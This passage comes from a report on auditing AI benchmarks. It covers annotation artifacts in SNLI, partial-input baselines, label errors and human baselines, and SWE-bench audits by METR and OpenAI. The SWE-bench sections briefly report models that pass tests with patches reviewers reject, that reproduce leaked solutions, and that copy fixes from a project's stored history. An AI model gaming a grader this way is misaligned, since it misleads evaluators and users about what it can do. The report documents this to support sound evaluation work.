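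The premises were captions that earlier crowdworkers had written for photos on Flickr. About 2,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk read these captions without seeing the photos. For each caption, they wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. The instructions gave the example of "Two dogs are running through a field", for which a worker could write "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". This produced 570,152 pairs, divided almost equally among the three labels.

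The team had four more workers label each of about 57,000 pairs, and at least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of cases. It also put each caption into only one of the training, validation and test sets. Neither precaution could reveal the workers' writing habits, because each new sentence is fine on its own and the habits show only across thousands of them.

When people write new captions based on existing ones, they can take shortcuts. The quickest way to write a true caption (entailment) is to make the original vaguer, changing dogs to animals or a guitar to an instrument. For a caption that might be true (neutral), they can add a motive or an adjective, and for a false one (contradiction), they can say that everyone is asleep. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found signs of all these habits in the word counts.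 "Outdoors", "animal" and "instrument" pointed to entailment, "tall" and "sad" to neutral, and "nobody" and "sleeping" to contradiction. "Cat" also pointed to contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Length was also a clue, since half of the new captions with 12 or more words were neutral and half of those with five or fewer were entailments. The instructions may partly explain these patterns, because their single example contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause, "to catch a stick".

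### Answering with the premise hidden

Nobody can tell whether "A man is sleeping" follows from a caption without reading the caption. A classifier given only the hypotheses should therefore do no better than one that always picks the most common label, which is correct 34.3% of the time on SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier that used only words and pairs of adjacent words from the hypotheses, and it scored 67.0%. It scored about 53% on MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with premises from sources such as fiction and telephone calls.

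Some of those right answers were lucky guesses. If a share g of the items contain clues that reveal their label and the classifier guesses among three labels on the rest, its accuracy is g + (1 − g)/3. This equals 0.67 when g ≈ 0.5, so roughly half of SNLI's test items contained such clues.

In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a neural model that saw only the hypothesis. On six of ten datasets, it scored higher than always guessing the most common label. It reached 69.0% on SNLI, about 35 points above that baseline, and gained about 20 points on MultiNLI. These were the two datasets for which people had been asked to write the hypotheses. In the five datasets where people only labelled pairs they were given, the gain on the test sets was never more than 6.5 points.

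The highest score, though, came on a dataset that a program had converted from another task. With the premise hidden, the classifier got 86.6%, more than the best published system scored with the whole item. It had learned, among other things, that "Experts were sentient" is likely to be true and "The campaign was sentient" is not. A person could also judge these sentences without the premise, and that knowledge would be just as useful elsewhere. In another converted dataset, bad grammar often meant that the hypothesis did not follow, a clue that is useless outside that dataset. Accuracy alone does not show which kind of clue a classifier used, so someone has to read the items.

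To see how the clues affected published scores, Gururangan and colleagues labeled a test item easy if their hypothesis-only classifier had labeled it correctly and hard if it had not. They then tested three strong models of the time, which received both the premise and the hypothesis.

| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
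| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

DIIN would probably score between 73% and 87% on text without clues. Its 73% on the hard items is likely an underestimate because some of those items contain clues that suggest the wrong answer, such as a true caption with "sleeping" in it. These should be harder than items with no clue. All three models are long obsolete, but researchers can make the same split for any benchmark and any model.

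### Running a partial-input baseline

A model that sees only part of each item is called a partial-input baseline. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the procedure in four steps:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep, such as the hypothesis, the question or the answer options.
2. Cut every training and test item down to that part.
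3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training items.
4. Test it on the reduced test items.

The auditor then compares the result with chance and with the share of the most common label. A score well above both shows that the dataset contains a shortcut, but a model given the whole item may not use it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) found that models given the full input still responded to changes in the premise. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that whether models use the shortcut depends on the task and the data. To find out whether a particular model uses it, the auditor needs test items on which the shortcut fails.

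A low score from a hypothesis-only model proves even less, because the full task can still be trivial. Feng and colleagues showed this by copying each SNLI item three times, giving each copy a different label, and replacing the premise with the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model can't beat chance because every hypothesis occurs equally often with all three labels, but a model that also sees the premise can read the answer there. A premise-only baseline would expose this trick, so in a second version they put one code word in each sentence, so that only the two words together identified the label. Both baselines fail on that version, even though the task is still trivial for a model that sees both sentences.

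They also found a milder case in the real SNLI. A hypothesis-only version of BERT scored 70.1%. When they added the last noun of the premise to its input, it scored 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items it had been missing. One of the items it now got right paired a caption about a boy smiling at the camera with "The young boy is crying". The model correctly answered contradiction from just "camera" and the hypothesis. In the training captions, children in front of cameras tend to smile.

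### Testing single words

A partial-input baseline gives one number for a whole dataset. To find the clues themselves, an auditor can test every word. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, start from a strong assumption: in a task that tests understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label. With three equally common labels, each label should then belong to about a third of the items that contain a given word. If n items contain the word, a share p of them have one particular label, and p₀ is the share one would expect, the test is

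z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

The denominator is the standard error of a share, so z is the number of standard errors between the observed and expected shares. If a word occurs in 900 items and 60% of them are contradictions, the standard error is √(0.333 × 0.667 / 900), or 1.57 percentage points. The observed share is 26.7 points above the expected 33.3%, so z is about 17.

SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and a few of them will seem linked to a label by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk of a false alarm, here 1%, by the number of words. That puts the cut-off at a z of about 5. A word that appears in 900 items reaches the cut-off if 41% of those items share a label, while a word that appears in 10,000 items needs only 36%. A common word can therefore have a very high z even if it is only weakly linked to any label.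 In SNLI, the two words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to".

A large z indicates that a link is real, but the auditor still has to work out whether it matters. In a benchmark of 10,000 items, always answering "contradiction" when the example word appears gets 540 of the 900 items with that word right instead of 300, which adds 2.4 points to overall accuracy. The formula also assumes that items are independent. If 90 workers had each written ten of the 900 items, and the correlation between items by the same worker were 0.3, the correction for clustered questions would divide z by √(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 1.9. The example word's z would fall to about 9, still far above the cut-off, but a word with a z of 7 would drop below it.

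Collecting more data in the same way does not remove these clues. Suppose "amazing" would otherwise appear equally often in positive and negative reviews, but writers discard a fraction r of the negative reviews that contain it. The positive share of the remaining reviews with that word is 1/(2 − r). If r is one half, that is 67%, whether the dataset has a thousand reviews or a million, although the excess over 50% is easier to detect in the larger dataset.

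Some dataset makers try to remove links between words and labels by adding or deleting items until no word predicts a label. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that balancing cannot remove every such clue without also removing what a program is meant to learn. In its toy training set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive reviews, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs once with each label, so the set is balanced, but a program can still memorise the four pairs of words and then fail on "not very good". Balancing pairs leaves the same problem with triples, and balancing every combination leaves nothing to learn. Deleting items can also create new clues. Gururangan and colleagues had noticed that removing all the contradictions that contain "no" makes "no" a sign of the other two labels.

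The other half of the objection is that many of these links are useful knowledge. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and an elephant is usually taller than a zebra. These defaults have exceptions, but a reader without them would understand very little, since most text leaves most things unsaid. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather give models richer context and let them ask a question or decline to answer when the context is too thin. They grant that balancing removes some bad clues.

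The two positions are closer than they look, because Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is a useful clue for anyone who just wants to sort film reviews. They would remove it only from a test of whether a machine understands how sentiment works. A deployed system can use such a clue if its link to the label holds on the target distribution. Next year's reviewers will still use "amazing" mostly as praise, but users have no similar reason to mention sleep in false statements. An auditor can run the word test, read the fifty words with the highest z for each label, and check the doubtful ones against a sample of labelled real inputs.

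### When a few people write most of the items

Shared instructions give all the writers some of the same habits. Each writer also has individual habits, which matter more when a few people write most of the items. In the Waseem data, for example, most of the sexist and racist posts came from three Twitter accounts. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) looked for the effects of individual habits in three datasets that record who wrote each item: MultiNLI, with 380 writers, and two sets of multiple-choice questions, CommonsenseQA with 132 and OpenBookQA with 84. One person had written 24% of the OpenBookQA questions.

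Adding the writer's identity to each item as an extra input to BERT raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI, although knowing who wrote an item should not help answer it. Accuracy also rose by 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA, but that could have been chance. BERT could also learn to recognise the most productive writers from the text alone, with F1 scores from 0.76 to 0.91 for the top five in CommonsenseQA. It did much worse on MultiNLI, where the work was spread more widely among writers.

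The researchers then split the data by writer, so that the test items came from people who had written none of the training items. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell in all five such splits, by 12 to 23 points compared with a random split of the same size, and by 17 points on average. These test sets were small, some with fewer than 60 questions, so the individual figures are rough. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell in about half the splits.

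Geva and colleagues checked whether questions by writers absent from the training set were simply harder. They took each of the five most productive writers in turn, moved 10% to 30% of that person's questions into the training set, and tested on the rest. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on both question sets but hardly changed on MultiNLI. A few more examples should have made little difference if the questions were just hard, so on those two sets the model had lacked examples of the writer's habits.

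In deployment, every user is a new writer. Developers who know who wrote each item can imitate this by putting all of a writer's items in either the training set or the test set. Hiring more writers also dilutes personal habits, but it doesn't reduce habits that come from the instructions. SNLI had 2,500 workers, and they all read the same example about two dogs in their instructions.

### Questions from people who can see the answer

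A question can also contain clues to its answer if its writer has read the passage that contains it. For the reading-comprehension benchmark *SQuAD* (2016), crowdworkers read a paragraph from Wikipedia, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the answers. The instructions encouraged them to use their own words, but someone who has just read that a bridge "opened to traffic in 1932" is likely to ask when the bridge opened to traffic. A program can then find the answer by looking for the sentence that shares the most words with the question. Someone who has not read the paragraph might type "how old is the harbour bridge", which shares only the word "bridge" with the sentence and requires subtracting 1932 from the current year.

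For Natural Questions (2019), Google started with queries that several people had typed into its search engine and that had a Wikipedia page among the top five results. Annotators then looked for the answer on that page. *ReQA* (2019), which reuses both datasets, reports that they found a short answer for only about 36% of the questions. In SQuAD's development and test sets, at least one of the additional workers marked a question as unanswerable in only 2.6% of cases. The SQuAD writers had started from the answer, so there nearly always was one. A system that always gives a short answer would lose almost nothing on SQuAD but would be wrong on most Natural Questions queries. A second version of SQuAD added unanswerable questions for this reason.

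Readers can often tell whether a question's writer already knew the answer. For *MoNaCo* (2025), a newer set of complex questions, 18 graduate students judged questions from several benchmarks. They thought the writer was less likely to have known the answer when the questions came from people looking for information, and they rated Natural Questions the most natural. A buyer can easily run the same test by mixing benchmark questions with real ones and asking a colleague to sort them.

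Test questions drawn from real queries can still differ from those a deployed system receives. Google selected only questions that several people ask and that Wikipedia has a page for, which leaves out nearly everything a customer would ask a bank about their own account.

### Multiple choice without the question

Multiple-choice benchmarks, still common in 2026, can also be checked with a partial-input test, in which the model sees the answer options but not the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option from the options alone in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. The last column of the table applies the same correction for lucky guesses as for SNLI.

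| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from options alone | Items that give themselves away |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version, ten options) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag (how a scene continues) | 25% | 87% | 83% |
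| GoldenSwag (cleaned subset of HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% | 91% |

Two of these benchmarks are repaired versions of earlier ones, but clues in both still reveal most of the answers. GoldenSwag selected its items partly to reduce choices-only accuracy. That accuracy fell for models that were only prompted, but a trained model found more clues than before. TruthfulQA cut the number of options to two after other researchers showed that picking the odd one out often gave the correct answer.

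Training greatly affects the result. Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro when Chandak and colleagues prompted it without training, so an auditor who stopped there would have underestimated the problem by half.

Stronger models can do well from the answer options alone without being trained to, but they may not be cheating. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models only the options from three benchmarks and read samples of their written reasoning. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Some of the reasoning was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or worked out what the question must have been. When models guessed at the question on ARC, the guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases they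 answered correctly and 9% of those they answered wrongly. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer, though these samples passed three standard checks. The models may also have seen some of the questions in training.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turned this into an audit tool. It counts an item as having a shortcut only if strong models answer it correctly from the options alone but guess the question wrong. On TruthfulQA, this criterion reduced the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%. The tool uses a language model to compare the guessed and actual questions, and its verdicts matched human ones 82% of the time, so the 6% is approximate. Across 12 benchmarks, ten models did no better on the items with shortcuts than on the others, and removing those items did not change the models' ranking.

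*BenchMarker* finds shortcuts in 12% of items in both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, whereas the trained classifier found far more in MMLU-Pro. The two methods detect different clues. A prompted model is given one item at a time and can detect an option that stands out from the others, while a model trained on thousands of options can learn how the writer of the wrong ones tends to phrase them. Such phrasing habits are a problem mainly when the system under test was trained on items from the same source, so a buyer of a general-purpose model has more reason to worry if the developer fine-tuned it on the benchmark's training set.

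Some test items have options that give no clue to the answer. In LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, the options in the 1,655 four-choice items only refer to numbered statements in the question, as in "ii and iii". *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64.2% on these items with the question and 22.8%, no better than chance, without it. But models did well without the question on the same researchers' own legal items, where each option was a statement that could be true or false by itself. Neither filtering the items nor rewriting the wrong options fixed this problem.

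Another approach is to make the options less informative. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) merged the options of several questions into one pool. Where there were enough questions, it first dropped those that two out of three models could answer without the accompanying text. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 88.7% to 81.2%. On MMLU-Pro it fell from 89.8% to 88.6%, while the much weaker Gemma 3 27B fell from 47.8% to 35.0%. A longer list of options also makes lucky guesses rarer, so these drops are upper limits on what the shortcuts contributed. For Gemini on MMLU-Pro, the shortcuts contributed at most 1.2 percentage points.

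### Items written by language models

Language models now write many test items, which is cheaper than hiring crowdworkers, but their sentences can also contain clues to the correct label. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave SNLI's original instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B and had each write hypotheses for a third of the training captions. Hypothesis-only classifiers scored between 86% and 96% on the models' sentences, compared with 72% on the human ones. Ten words were enough to score over 60%. GPT-4 most often contradicted a caption by saying that people were swimming, and the phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in its 133,629 training pairs.

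Checking the labels would not have revealed this. The researchers agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample of 300, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI. The models date from 2023, and a newer one with a better prompt may well produce more varied text. But *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) reports that wrong answers written by different models still tend to resemble each other and not those written by people.

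The clues are strongest when the right and wrong answers come from different writers. In HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting made-up statements, people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the incorrect ones. The correct answers are 11.6 tokens (words or pieces of words) shorter on average, and a rule that always picks the shortest answer scores 95.9 out of 100. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* (2026) also reports that a classifier that only counts words separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.966, meaning it ranked a random correct answer above a random incorrect one 96.6% of the time. The researchers dropped HaluEval from their study and kept two benchmarks in which each wrong answer is a small edit of the right one, so length doesn't reveal which is correct.

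*SUREON* (2026), a set of questions about videos of surgery, initially had the same problem. Its correct answers came from transcripts, but a language model had invented the wrong ones, which were shorter and vaguer. *SUREON* rebuilt the wrong answers from retrieved material to match the correct ones in wording and level of detail, and used several models so that no single model's style would mark an answer as wrong. A company that writes its own test set with a language model can take the same precautions, and should then train a classifier on the answers alone to check whether they worked.

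## Checking the labels and the scoring rule

A benchmark item produces a misleading result if its label is wrong or if the scoring rule rejects answers that users would accept, even when the item is well chosen and contains no clues to the answer. To find out how often this happens, an auditor has to ask people to judge the items again.

### Turning votes into one answer

Dataset makers usually have several annotators label each item and keep the majority's choice as the reference label. This removes occasional mistakes, but it also hides real differences in how annotators understand an item, so the test set no longer shows how many people would object to the "right" answer.

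Suppose 60% of people would call a comment toxic and 40% would not. A majority vote of five randomly chosen annotators will label it toxic only 68% of the time, so nearly a third of such comments will get a reference label that most people disagree with. With 100 annotators, the vote will match most people's view 97% of the time. But a classifier that calls the comment toxic will still give 40% of people an answer they consider wrong.

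Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of about 3,100 SNLI and MultiNLI items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The new majority label differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MultiNLI items. One SNLI caption describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the original annotators said this followed from the caption, but 93 of the 100 new ones said it might or might not be true. On another item, where a person gliding under a parachute is said to be "falling to safety", the new annotators split 50 to 50.

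Careless work could also produce such splits, so the researchers screened the annotators. Applicants had to get five easy items right, and about 40% failed. About one in ten later items was a hidden check with a known answer, and anyone who scored below 75% on these checks lost access to the task. A separate group of 100 people then labelled 200 sampled items from each dataset. Their majority label matched the first group's on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MultiNLI items, so most of the majority labels were reproducible.

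Leading models of the time, such as BERT and RoBERTa, were about 90% accurate on the items annotators agreed on most and about 50% accurate on those they agreed on least. Nie and colleagues therefore doubt that further gains on the disputed items would mean much. But they deliberately chose the disputed part of each dataset. The changed labels make up about 4% of SNLI's full development set and 5% of MultiNLI's, not counting any errors in the items they did not relabel.

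### Scoring against each annotator

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, propose a scoring method that accounts for disagreement between annotators but discounts their labeling slips. They compare a classifier's answer with each annotator's stable opinion, meaning the label that person would give most often if asked about the same item many times.

The method starts with annotators who labelled the same item twice. If a person departs from their stable opinion with probability f, their two labels differ with probability r = 2f(1 − f). Solving for f gives

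f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

The researchers applied this to 1.8 million online comments released by Jigsaw, a Google unit. On comments that between 55% and 60% of annotators had called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so f was 17.6%. The next step removes the slips from the votes. If a share p of annotators voted "toxic", the estimated share who hold that opinion is

p* = (p − f) / (1 − 2f)

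with any negative result set to zero. For a comment with six votes for "toxic" and four against, the estimate rises from 60% to 65%. The paper expresses this as shares of all votes: 54% are stable opinions that the comment is toxic, 28% are stable opinions that it is not, and 18% are slips. Finally, a program draws ten labels per comment in the estimated proportions and scores the classifier against all ten.

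A classifier based on a popular design from a public competition achieved an AUC of 0.973 at ranking toxic comments above harmless ones when tested against the majority labels. Its AUC fell to 0.726 when it was tested against annotators' stable opinions. Precision fell only from 53% to 51%, but recall fell from 83% to 50%. Even a hypothetical classifier that always gave the majority's answer would reach an AUC of only 0.734. Its recall would be 49%, because about half of the stable opinions that a comment is toxic concern comments that most annotators consider harmless.

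A newer model could not avoid this limit, because it comes from the annotators. The exact limit is uncertain. When the researchers estimated f by a method that needs no repeated labels, the imaginary classifier reached 0.806. The limit also assumes a yes-or-no answer, so a model that ranked comments by the share of people who object could have a higher AUC, although a moderation system must eventually remove a comment or leave it up.

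Gordon and colleagues could check the adjustment in 2,662 cases where the same person had labelled a comment at least three times, which shows that person's usual opinion directly. The adjustment brought accuracy 27% closer to the figure based on those opinions and AUC 36% closer, so most of the error remained.

Majority labels do much less harm where people mostly agree. The imaginary classifier's accuracy was still 99.7% on deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses and 91.1% on naming objects in small images, but it fell to 62.6% on judging the credibility of news articles.

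*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) traces disagreement to the annotator, the item and the context, and opposes attempts to eliminate it. But a company with a written moderation policy wants that policy applied, whatever annotators think, so a split vote is a reason to clarify the policy. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) advise dataset makers to decide in advance whether annotators should give their own views or apply a single rule. A buyer needs to know which the benchmark's makers chose.

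### Labels that are wrong

Some labels are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for such errors in ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. To avoid checking every label by hand, they had a classifier predict a label for each item without having trained on that item, and used the predictions to estimate how many labels were wrong. They then flagged that number of items, starting with those where the classifier most strongly preferred a different label. Five crowdworkers reviewed each flagged item, or each item in a sample for the two largest datasets. The researchers counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five confirmed it.

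On average, 51% of the flagged labels were errors by this definition, which put the error rate across the ten test sets at 3.3% or more. Among the text datasets, the rate was 1.1% for newsgroup posts, 2.9% for IMDB film reviews and 3.9% for Amazon reviews. The true rates may be higher, since nobody checked the items the program did not flag.

However, many of these "errors" are disagreements. A majority of the workers agreed on a different label for only 173 of the 725 errors in the IMDB test set. For the other 552, no answer had a majority. So about 0.7% of the IMDB labels were clearly wrong and another 2.2% were disputed.

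A wrong label lowers the score of a system that answers correctly, but a system trained on data from the same source can learn the same mistakes and gain from them. Suppose such a system correctly answers 95 of 100 items, all 95 of which are labelled correctly, and its wrong answers match wrong labels on three of the other five. It scores 98%. Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this in image datasets. On the mislabelled images, the models that scored highest against the original labels scored lowest against the corrected ones, but correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of models on the whole test set.

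### What "better than humans" was compared with

Wrong labels also lower the human scores that systems are compared with. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, the best systems beat the human baseline on six of ten tasks, which led to claims of superhuman performance. Declerck and colleagues examined how the benchmark's makers and others produced the baselines.

On most tasks, people had answered only 100 questions, while the systems answered the whole test set. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the humans scored 89.0% and the best system 92.4%. With 100 questions, the human score has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the difference could be chance. The method for combining people's answers also varied. Some tasks used the majority of five answers, and another averaged individual scores. For the first version of SQuAD, the human score came from comparing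 one annotator's answer with those of the others. Workers on one reading task earned an average of $3.60 an hour, which gave them little reason to take care.

Some reference answers were also wrong. One passage says that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the benchmark's answer to "is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel" is "true". Another item lists "Mass of the object" as a correct answer and "The object's mass" as an incorrect one. People lose points for sensible answers to such questions, while a system trained on similar items may learn to repeat the mistakes.

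On the disputed MultiNLI items, the choice of labels changed how the best model compared with people. The model scored 67.4% against the original labels, and the majority vote of the fresh group of 100 people scored 66%. Against the new labels, the model scored 63.5% and the people 86%. The people labelled only 200 of the items, but the 22-point gap between them and the model is far too large for the small sample to explain.

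Declerck and colleagues concluded that the claims of superhuman performance were not justified, but they did not claim that humans were better. The systems they discussed are now obsolete, and the flaws they found in the baselines don't show what current models can do. But a buyer who reads that a model is "above human level" should ask who the humans were, how many items they answered and whether they worked under the same rules as the model.

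### Patches that pass the tests but not the reviewer

Many benchmarks use a program to score answers. In SWE-bench, the program runs two groups of tests on the agent's patch, or proposed code change. The first group fails on the old code and should pass if the patch fixes the problem. The second checks that everything else still works. A project's maintainers also run tests, but they reject patches for other reasons too, such as code that is hard to read.

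In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how much this matters. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers had screened for quality. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 patches, covering 95 tasks, by five models, of which the oldest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether to accept each patch or request changes, without being told whether a person or a model had written it. In the main analysis, they saw only patches that had passed the tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected.

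Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still 24.2 percentage points below their test scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

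Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests about 58% of the time and satisfied the maintainers about 23% of the time. METR's standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% baseline, which has a margin of about 13 points because it rests on 47 patches. The adjusted gap would still be large at either end of that range, at about 16 points if the true baseline were 55% and about 30 if it were 81%. The unadjusted figures are better for a buyer who wants to know how often a first attempt will get past equally strict reviewers, while the adjusted ones are better for comparing the models' patches with human work.

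Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the code or did not fix the reported problem. METR also tried a looser standard that required a patch to be only 80% of the way to an acceptable one, but the scores were still about half the test scores. The tests rarely rejected valid patches. Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 tasks and found a valid one for only one task.

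METR's main caveat is that the agents had no chance to revise their patches in response to a reviewer's comments, as a human developer usually would. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. Trials with real users can include feedback and revision. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks and might have recognised some of the human patches.

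Newer models still fall well short when maintainers set the standard. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain. A solution that misses any essential criterion scores zero. Agents must also meet requirements that a good developer would infer, such as fixing every instance of a bug when the request mentions only one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Cognition sells a coding agent and chose large, difficult tasks, so these scores do not measure the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments for current models on ordinary work.

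### How OpenAI withdrew two recommendations

METR mostly checked patches that had passed, whereas OpenAI started with tasks that its models kept failing. OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and keeping 500. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the task did not specify. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description never mentioned, and the remaining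 5.1% had other problems. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Another task describes one fault in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found hard. That is 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them could score at most 84%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%.

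OpenAI also found that solutions had leaked into models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had information about the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on every task for up to 15 turns. Each of the three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such hints. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks affected.

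Leaks distort scores most when the tests are also too strict. For example, a test may require a function to be called "get_annotation" when the task description doesn't give that name. A model that has memorized the original fix can produce the name, but one working only from the description has no way to determine it, so passing such a task reflects memory more than skill.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of these tasks. Both began with an automatic filter that examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, with access to its code, and a researcher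 made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers examined each flagged task, and they found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. The true share could be higher, since only the automatic filter checked the other 445 tasks.

The flaws in the two benchmarks affect scores in different directions.

| Flaw | Effect on the score | Example |
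|---|---|---|
| Tests that cover too little | Raises it | An incomplete fix passes |
| Leaked solutions | Raises it | A model remembers the original fix |
| Over-strict tests | Lowers it | A correct function fails because it has a different name |
| Missing requirements | Lowers it | The task describes one fault and the tests cover three |
| Misleading instructions | Lowers it | The task asks for one space and the test expects two |

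The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the source of the last example, also reports another kind of leak. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June because some models copied the solution from the project's stored history. After the firm switched to another benchmark, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points in the firm's coding index and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

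A buyer cannot correct a Pro score just by allowing for the 30% of tasks that are broken. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be 73% by the agents' count and 66% by the engineers'. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. Tests that check too little can explain at most 30 of the 56 passes, or 69 of the 105. On the rest, the model must have inferred, guessed or remembered what the tests required.

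Outsiders also can't rescore the models on just the sound tasks. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task in either audit. This matters more because OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with the audit results, the hidden requirements, the checks for leaks and a separate score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

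### Auditing a sample of labels

An audit of failed answers will mostly find flaws that lower the score, and an audit of passed answers will mostly find flaws that raise it. An auditor therefore needs samples of both:

1. Write down the standard that the deployment's users apply, including what counts as success when a request is unclear.
2. Run the system on the benchmark, then draw one random sample from the answers scored right and another from those scored wrong.
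3. Ask at least three people who know the work to judge each answer independently, without showing them the reference label or the score.
4. Mix in human answers that users have already accepted, to see how often the judges reject good work. Show some items twice, some time apart, to see how often the judges contradict themselves.
5. Where the judges disagree with the benchmark, record whether the cause is a wrong label, a missing requirement, or a rule that is too strict or too lax. Keep items that split the judges in a separate group.
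6. Recalculate the score and keep the verdict on every item.

If A is the original score, a the share of "right" answers that the judges reject, and b the share of "wrong" answers that they accept, then

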